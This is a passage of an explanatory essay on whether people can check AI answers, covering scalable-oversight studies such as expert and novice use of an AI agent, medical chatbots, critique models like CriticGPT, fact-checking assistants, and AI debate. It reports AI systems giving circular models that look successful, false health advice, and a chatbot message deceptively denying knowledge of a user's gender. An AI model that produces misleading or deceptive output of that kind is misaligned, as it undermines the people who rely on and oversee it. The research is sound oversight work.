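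The figure also leaves out private life, where most people asking about medicine, law or tax are novices. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which about one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information at least monthly. The share is probably higher now.

Neither figure shows that people use AI more heavily where they know less. To tell, we would also need to know what share of their tasks is unfamiliar. If 30% of someone's tasks were outside their occupation but only 16.8% of their AI use was, they would be using AI less heavily on unfamiliar work than on familiar work.

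### A model that predicted its own labels

Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent, a program that can carry out many steps of a job by itself. Five were data scientists, five were designers, five were product managers and five were software engineers. They had 30 minutes for a task from a data-science hiring test and thought aloud as they worked.

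The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on how they work. Participants were told in the instructions that the dataset did not record who had left. They therefore had to create their own label, a substitute for the missing information, and consider what a model trained on it could really show.

When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the instructions, its solution contained an error called label leakage. As an invented example, suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than 55 hours a week and rarely meets their manager as "leaving". It then trains a model to predict those labels from working hours and meetings with managers. The model scores above 90% because it only has to reproduce the rule the agent used to make the labels, so nobody learns anything about which employees actually leave. A data scientist would see the high score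 as a reason to check how the agent made the labels, but most other people would see it as success.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated data-science experience. The experts were all five data scientists, two product managers and one engineer. Each participant submitted a notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary. Its validity score measures how well it avoided four kinds of mistake, including leakage. The understanding score comes from five questions about the participant's own work, such as which inputs the model used and whether it was circular.

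| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Code that ran from start to finish, with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Leakage among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Noticed the leakage in their own model | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

The novices' notebooks were more complete by 14.6% on average, but the novices understood much less of what was in them. One designer submitted a notebook with every required part but scored zero on understanding. The designer had sent the agent two messages, the first mostly copied from the instructions.

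No novice realised that their model was circular. Two experts, both data scientists, recognised the problem, but neither of their notebooks contained it. None of the eleven people whose notebooks did contain it noticed, including four experts. Expertise may have helped two people avoid the error, but it did not help anyone catch it afterwards. Two novices also trained models without leakage, apparently without knowing it was a risk.

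Knowing the field helped experts understand the work only if they stayed involved in it. Some experts had the highest understanding scores in the study, and no novice scored above 60%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One passed the job to three further agents, did not look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

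That involvement took time, and the seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding Ma and colleagues could score. The short session probably made this trade-off harsher than in ordinary work, since real job applicants had several days for the same task.

Ma and colleagues rightly describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. All 20 participants worked for one company and rated their own expertise. A rough test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the difference in understanding, so even that large gap could be due to chance. The recordings of what participants did are more informative than the averages because they show where individual checks failed.

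### Doubt without knowing where to look

Some novices suspected the agent might be wrong. The participant least willing to trust AI with data-science work, a designer, kept reading the agent's output but admitted they could not "really pick out issues" in it. Another designer read most of the agent's responses aloud, almost line by line. Both scored 38% on validity, below the novice average. They had doubts and made an effort, but did not know what a mistake would look like.

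A third designer spent the session asking the agent about the concepts involved. The designer ended up with almost no notebook and could not recall the specifics afterwards. Half an hour of explanation did not give a newcomer the knowledge the second step requires, though it might be a start for someone with weeks to learn.

Other novices asked AI to do the checking. One had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks, but neither found the leakage. Asking about the requirements was not enough, because a notebook can include everything required and still rely on a circular model.

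Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with an AI tool they used to help with grading. Their instructions included a specific item on leakage, but the tool still sometimes missed leakage. The human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on that item. So telling a checker what to look for does not guarantee that it will check properly.

In a second exercise, without AI, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook about how employees used an AI tool. One planted error was that the analysis left out everyone who had not adopted the tool, and 70% of participants caught it. The notebook's text stated this choice, so participants could judge it as they read.

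People had to compare the text with the results to catch another error, and nobody caught it. The notebook showed correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean. An attentive reader might need only a rough idea of what a correlation is to see that there was practically no correlation to explain. Experts missed the error too, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason. People seem to have judged whether the claims sounded reasonable without checking them against the numbers.

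### Medical questions: asking and judging

Bean and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

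Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
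| A relevant condition came up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition (the control group's odds were 1.76 times theirs) and about as well at choosing what to do. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

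The top three rows of the table separate errors of asking from errors of judging. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with a user. The drop comes from errors of asking, along with some cases where the models misunderstood users. Because of errors of judging, users then named a relevant condition in about a third of cases at most, leaving roughly half or more of the right suggestions unused.

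The main problem with users' questions was missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which steered the model towards one explanation. A patient may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning alongside a headache, whereas a doctor knows to ask about it.

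Errors in asking the question occur before any of the five steps. They raise the AI's error rate, e, so a novice can get worse answers than an expert from the same model. In fields where the hard part is describing the problem, it may therefore be wrong to assume that novices get fewer wrong answers because they ask easier questions.

Users misjudged the models' suggestions, dropping right ones and keeping wrong ones, so they both under-relied and over-relied on the same chatbot. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so the users' judgement added less than five percentage points.

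Most users had little to go on except how the answers sounded. Two users' explanations of their choices suggested they had treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another user seems to have deliberately withheld some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. This can work, but only if the withheld detail would distinguish one condition from another, and choosing such a detail takes some medical knowledge.

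Sometimes the conversation gave the user no clue that the model could easily have given the opposite advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the part of the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human users. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients did not tend to be the ones that were hard for people. In oversight experiments, a weaker model standing in for a human judge may likewise fail on different cases than a person would.

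Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms and suggest fewer irrelevant conditions. That could reduce errors caused by incomplete descriptions without giving users a better way to tell which suggestions are right. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit. Their figures are therefore good evidence that people can still go wrong with a model that scores well on its own, but not good evidence of how often people misuse the chatbots of late 2026.

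### How AI advice displaces "I don't know"

People who think they already have the answer usually have no reason to look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice stops people from thinking "I don't know". In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

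In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for advice on each question. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants also gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, but neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
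|---|---|---|---|
| First (live AI) | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second (prepared AI answers) | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third (with confidence ratings) | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth (payment reminders) | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the groups with no money at stake, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet people with AI were much more confident. In the third experiment, the average confidence of unpaid participants was 29.6 out of 100 among those without AI and 75.9 among those who could consult it.

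Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, people who had AI and money at stake were right 16% of the time, declined to answer 8% of the time, and were wrong the other 76%. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI would lose about 3 cents, mostly because they declined far more often.

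When money was at stake in the fourth experiment, participants asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't, and they got more answers right. Money also made people somewhat more willing to decline, whether or not they had AI, although the increase was not always significant. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken this effect, but the data did not support that.

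Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most films could reasonably prefer its answer to "I don't know". The current models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did better, often answering these questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one.

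The experiments still show that people carry their habits over to an area where the AI fails, and that advice can make them feel knowledgeable without teaching them anything. Nobody has tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right. If it does, users of a good model would rarely doubt its answers, including the occasional wrong ones they need to catch.

### Friendly answers and inflated scores

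The way a chatbot talks can also make people less cautious. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what the participants believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information. Participants trusted the assistant more when its style was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that this style made participants less likely to call on a common belief that gives people a reason for caution, namely that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

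Some of the claims were absurd, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Most adults know enough to doubt that, so tone may have an effect even when people have some relevant knowledge. But participants only rated how credible the information was, so this is evidence about trust and only indirectly about reliance.

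In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and finance. Everyone saw a chatbot's answers, three of them right and three wrong. In half of the conditions, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite its plain answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening of "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one. Both versions gave the same facts, so the extra agreement came from the style, which carried no information about accuracy.

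People also misjudge how well they do with an AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The participants solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample without AI averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT probably did help, though less than the participants thought.

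Participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. This could explain why they overrated their own scores, since anyone who mostly adopted its answers would be off by a similar amount. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often copied in the question and accepted the reply.

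After each problem, participants rated how confident they were in their answer. Average confidence was 82.5 out of 100 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues calculated how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the average score was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a person who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have found somewhat more errors than by rechecking at random, but would have missed many.

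The most publicised result, that people who know more about AI overestimate themselves more, is based on a weak correlation. Fernandes and colleagues measured three parts of AI literacy: technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Only technical understanding had a significant link to overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and the researchers advise caution. The university's summary that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence" is therefore too strong. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The two findings can both be true, because someone can catch more errors than average and still overestimate how many they catch.

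People's accounts of how much they check may be equally unreliable. Before the data-science task, Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-level scale, how closely they involve themselves when working with AI. Observers then rated how involved they were during the task. Novices rated themselves about one level too high on average, and none rated themselves too low. Experts' self-ratings were almost exactly right on average. But participants were describing their usual work, so some novices may be more involved on work they know well.

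### Checks that people skip or misread

People may not check an answer when it matters, even when they have the means to. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, every question had a search button next to it, and participants could open any other website or chatbot. With their consent, a browser extension recorded what they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Whether they checked depended more on their existing opinion of chatbots than on anything about the answer.

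This pattern is inefficient because checking helps most when people check wrong answers more often than right ones. Participants also almost never used the sources the chatbot supplied. Its links accounted for 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Searching may still be useful, since people may search more when a question is hard, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first to show they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, based on misleading search results. A participant who searched could easily have found a page that seemed to confirm the mistake.

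A person can suspect an error, look in the right place and run a test, but still misread the result. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. To read conflicting sources correctly, a person has to know which ones to believe, so the layperson again faces the original problem of choosing between experts.

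Liao and Sundar tested a tool that took over much of the work of checking. Some participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported a health assistant's answer, others had to click it before continuing, a third group saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth had no tool. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked. McVerry reports that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option, so about half did not check a medical claim even when it took one click.

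People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, but that can't explain an effect among those who had to click. A more serious limitation is that the assistant's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious.

A person who finds a mistake still has to act on it. The Greek teachers who let an AI's harsh grade stand may have failed at this step. People working outside their field may also have no answer of their own to replace the AI's. In Ma and colleagues' study, the designer least willing to trust AI felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do work they did not know how to do, but asked anyway because they saw no other way to complete the task.

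## AI assistants that help people check answers

Someone who can't check an AI's answer alone can use another AI, or the same one, as an assistant. In the simplest version, the assistant gives the person a critique of the answer, a verdict on whether it is right, or a list of candidate answers to choose from. A critique mainly helps the person see where an error could be, but they still have to decide whether it is one. A verdict handles every step of checking except acting on the result. In both cases, the person has to judge the assistant as well as the answer.

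### Chatting with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment with a chat assistant. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read it. Participants could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

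| Share of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each figure for people in the experiment comes from four participants answering 100 questions. Each task had a fifth participant, whom Bowman and colleagues left out for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about novices, but it removed the two people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not.

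Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and doubt that the MMLU participants were checking the model's claims. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Hard questions could also produce longer conversations, so the message counts don't establish whether participants were checking.

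A rough calculation shows that the simpler strategy could explain the whole gain. With four options per question, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score about 57%, as these participants did alone. Suppose they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know. When Bowman and colleagues asked the model each question directly, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, it was right 57.2% of the time. The expected score is then:

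0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they can't answer, which is probably too generous. But it shows that a person and a model together can score higher than either alone, even if the person catches none of the model's errors. The gain would shrink as models became able to answer every question their users can.

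The strategy can't explain the QuALITY result, because participants hadn't read the story. Some asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the text, which gave them evidence besides the assistant's own claims.

In a longer version of the paper, also called *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), which most people know little about. Each of 192 participants discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, which had got exactly one of the four wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. Before the conversation, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options, a minimal form of debate.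 They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, or 21% of the 192, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was wrong but consistent.

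### Critiques of summaries and code

A critique may be more useful to a novice than an open conversation because it identifies what to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned a video game. The story's narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve" at the end, so a reader with the story can confirm the flaw quickly.

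People who saw a model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. But a checker also has to avoid finding fault with good answers, which a count of flaws doesn't measure.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell flawed answers from good ones with how well they could name the flaw. They found no clear evidence that larger models came closer to naming flaws as well as they could detect flawed answers. A model's critique may therefore leave out information the model has about an error.

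In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so they knew where the errors were. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

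In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews missed fewer serious problems than reviews by people working alone, but were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people working alone. So the reviewers helped mainly by deleting false objections. They were experienced programmers, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who can't read code could do the same.

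Tests on inserted bugs may also overstate how well a critic catches a model's own mistakes. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, so CriticGPT may miss the kinds of errors that ChatGPT tends to make, and bugs added by humans may not be of those kinds. McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced, but human reviewers had already caught all of those. Neither set covers the most worrying errors, which are the ones that the model makes and people miss.

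In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. Whenever it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted critiques that were wrong.

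### What a fact-checking assistant should show

One part of an AI assistant's output can hurt people's judgement while another part helps it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied these parts separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

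The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average participant working alone. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for these 280 sentences and the assistant's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, which was more accurate than either alone.

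Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing people the assistant's output, each with a separate group, and had another group work unaided. The table compares the main results on the 280 low-confidence sentences with those of the unaided group.

| What participants saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
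| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict, quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The full output helped participants most when the assistant was right, and their accuracy reached 84% to 86%. But it misled them most when the assistant was wrong, so it brought no significant improvement overall. Showing two contrasting outputs avoided over-reliance, perhaps because participants ignored both.

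Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Participants in this group never saw the assistant's verdict. When that verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, so the quotations did not visibly reduce accuracy in those cases.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is not strong. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine comparisons there is a sizeable chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The quotations also no longer helped in a later round, when participants had more practice and unaided people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The full output with verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate overall.

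Practice may also explain part of the best result in the study. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people with quotations judged the low-confidence sentences and the assistant judged the rest. Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% for unaided people in the first round, but people with more practice reached 90.3% without help.

### Lists of candidate answers

An assistant can also offer several answers and let the person choose. Shi and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a method adapted from Xu and colleagues' 2026 work. The model proposed up to three answers, each with a short reason. The researchers showed them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, hoping that people would notice when its first choice was wrong.

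The full study had 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions (no assistance, the candidate list and the subtask method). The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan and whether a chatbot's message was deceptive.

With the candidate list, the accuracy of the majority answer moved from 62.5% to 61.7%. That looks almost harmless, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the items Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and wrong on 34.7%, so the two changes nearly cancel:

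Gain on items Sonnet got right: 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points

Loss on items Sonnet got wrong: 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6 points

Net change: 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

If Sonnet had been wrong on only 10% of the items, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy by 5 points, despite the lower catch rate.

The list often contained the right answer, but people rarely picked it if Sonnet's first choice was wrong. When another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose it in the deception task, and 16% did in a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

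Hiding the ranking was probably not enough, because people could still infer it from how the reasons were worded. In one deception item, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. Sonnet's reason for calling the message honest was that the denial was truthful. Its reason for calling it deceptive, the correct answer, began with "one could argue". All three unassisted people recognised the deception, compared with one of the three who saw the list.

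The subtask method also lowered the catch rate. It used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was supposed to leave uncertain parts to the person. But on questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. People were therefore mostly reviewing the model's answers, much as they would have with an ordinary assistant.

### How far to trust the drop in catch rates

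Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because they collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small. Just 11 people made all the unassisted judgements about robot plans, so a few unusually careful participants could have affected that result.

The effects also varied greatly between tasks. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. On factual questions that normally require a web search, the candidate list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants could not search the web, so people chose between answers the model had produced from memory.

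The exact size of the drop in catch rates is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more believable because it appeared with two models and two kinds of assistance. Jain and colleagues' separate groups also did worse on wrong verdicts when they saw the full output.

One way to avoid the drop is to have people and models answer separately, then choose between their answers. Always choosing the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted majority had it would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to approach this by routing each question to the source that seemed more reliable, usually based on confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

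Routing by confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe robot plans, it blocked 39 corrections that people had made because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer five times out of five. Jain and colleagues' routing worked better partly because their assistant's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. Assistance can also make routing less effective, since people who have seen a model's answer have less to add when a question is routed to them.

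### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Web searches give people information from outside the model, but people may use it badly. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants estimated the chance that each option was right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online for about 20 minutes per question. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

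Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. For a Lojban translation, these included the meanings of the two words that differed between the options. The suggestions were meant to help participants work out where an error could be, which novices often fail to do.

Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%. Another ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results don't suggest that the AI's answers made people more accurate than searching alone.

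Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. On a question the AI had got wrong, one participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

Becoming more confident after finding no contradiction can be reasonable, because a search is more likely to turn one up when the answer is wrong. But people who weighed their findings correctly should, on average, have become less confident in wrong answers. These participants became more confident, so they probably gave too much weight to finding no contradiction. The result comes from only 12 questions that the AI got wrong, and a few with misleading search results could have contributed to it. Participants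 moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they picked up some signs of error.

The suggestions were part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which suggestions would probably lead a novice towards the right answer. The experts chose 39% of the suggestions overall, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority. A participant who followed the others could spend all 20 minutes finding facts that agreed with the AI without discovering its mistake.

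The bias persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every right answer. Their confidence in wrong AI answers still rose after research. In the first wave, people with the suggestions were slightly less accurate than those without them, but this difference disappeared in the second wave.

### When a second opinion adds information

Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, and an assistant that checks them endorses 90% of the right ones. If the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the AI and also endorses 90% of the wrong ones, the chance that an answer is right stays at 80% whether the assistant endorses it or objects. Goldman's second expert, who would agree with the first whether or not the first was right, is a similar case. If the assistant endorses only 40% of the wrong answers, an endorsement raises the chance to 90% and an objection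 lowers it to 40%. This would help even a user who understood nothing about the subject.

An assistant can be useful in this way without being more accurate than the model it checks. On seven of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. With the candidate list, people often dropped those corrections and accepted Sonnet's answer. Recchia and colleagues' suggestions also came from the model that had written the answer, so a fact missing from the answer could easily be missing from the suggestions too.

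Jain and colleagues' quotations came from web pages and could contradict the assistant that selected them. Search results also came from outside the model but did not help on their own, so people also need information in a form they can use. None of these experiments isolated the effect of overlap between the assistant's errors and those in the answers. Still, their results suggest that help raises the catch rate only if it includes information whose errors differ from those in the answer being checked.

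## Debate between AIs before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AIs compete for the judge's verdict, so each gains from exposing the other's mistakes and omissions. The opposing AI takes over suspecting and locating errors, two steps at which novices often fail. The judge still has to understand the objection and decide whether it is sound.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game:

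1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. That AI wins and the other loses.

During training, two copies of a model would play this game many times and learn from the judge's verdicts. The model could then answer users without a debate, because training should have taught it to give answers it can defend.

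The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central. If the claim is true, an AI that opens with a false answer usually loses to an opponent that explains the error, so honesty becomes the best way to win. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of two AIs debating where a person should go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that last statement would miss important information. The exchange stays short because each AI attacks one weak point in the other's case instead of covering every consideration.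 An AI loses the debate if it drops its first suggestion and proposes Hawaii instead.

### Tracing a false count to a single number

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could settle a question that would take the judge too long to work through. Their example is counting prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

In a small example of such a debate, one AI claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge doesn't know the answer and doesn't want to test all 100 numbers. When the other AI disputes the claim, the first has to say how many of those primes are in each half of the range. The opponent picks the half with the wrong count, and the first AI has to split the count for that half in the same way.

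| Range | First AI's counts | True counts | Part the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |

The first AI now has to name two primes between 89 and 91. If it names 89 and 91, the opponent replies that 7 × 13 = 91, which a judge who knows nothing about primes can check on a calculator. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the disputed total. The first AI could have placed the error elsewhere, but it could not have removed it. A range of a million numbers would have to be halved about 20 times.

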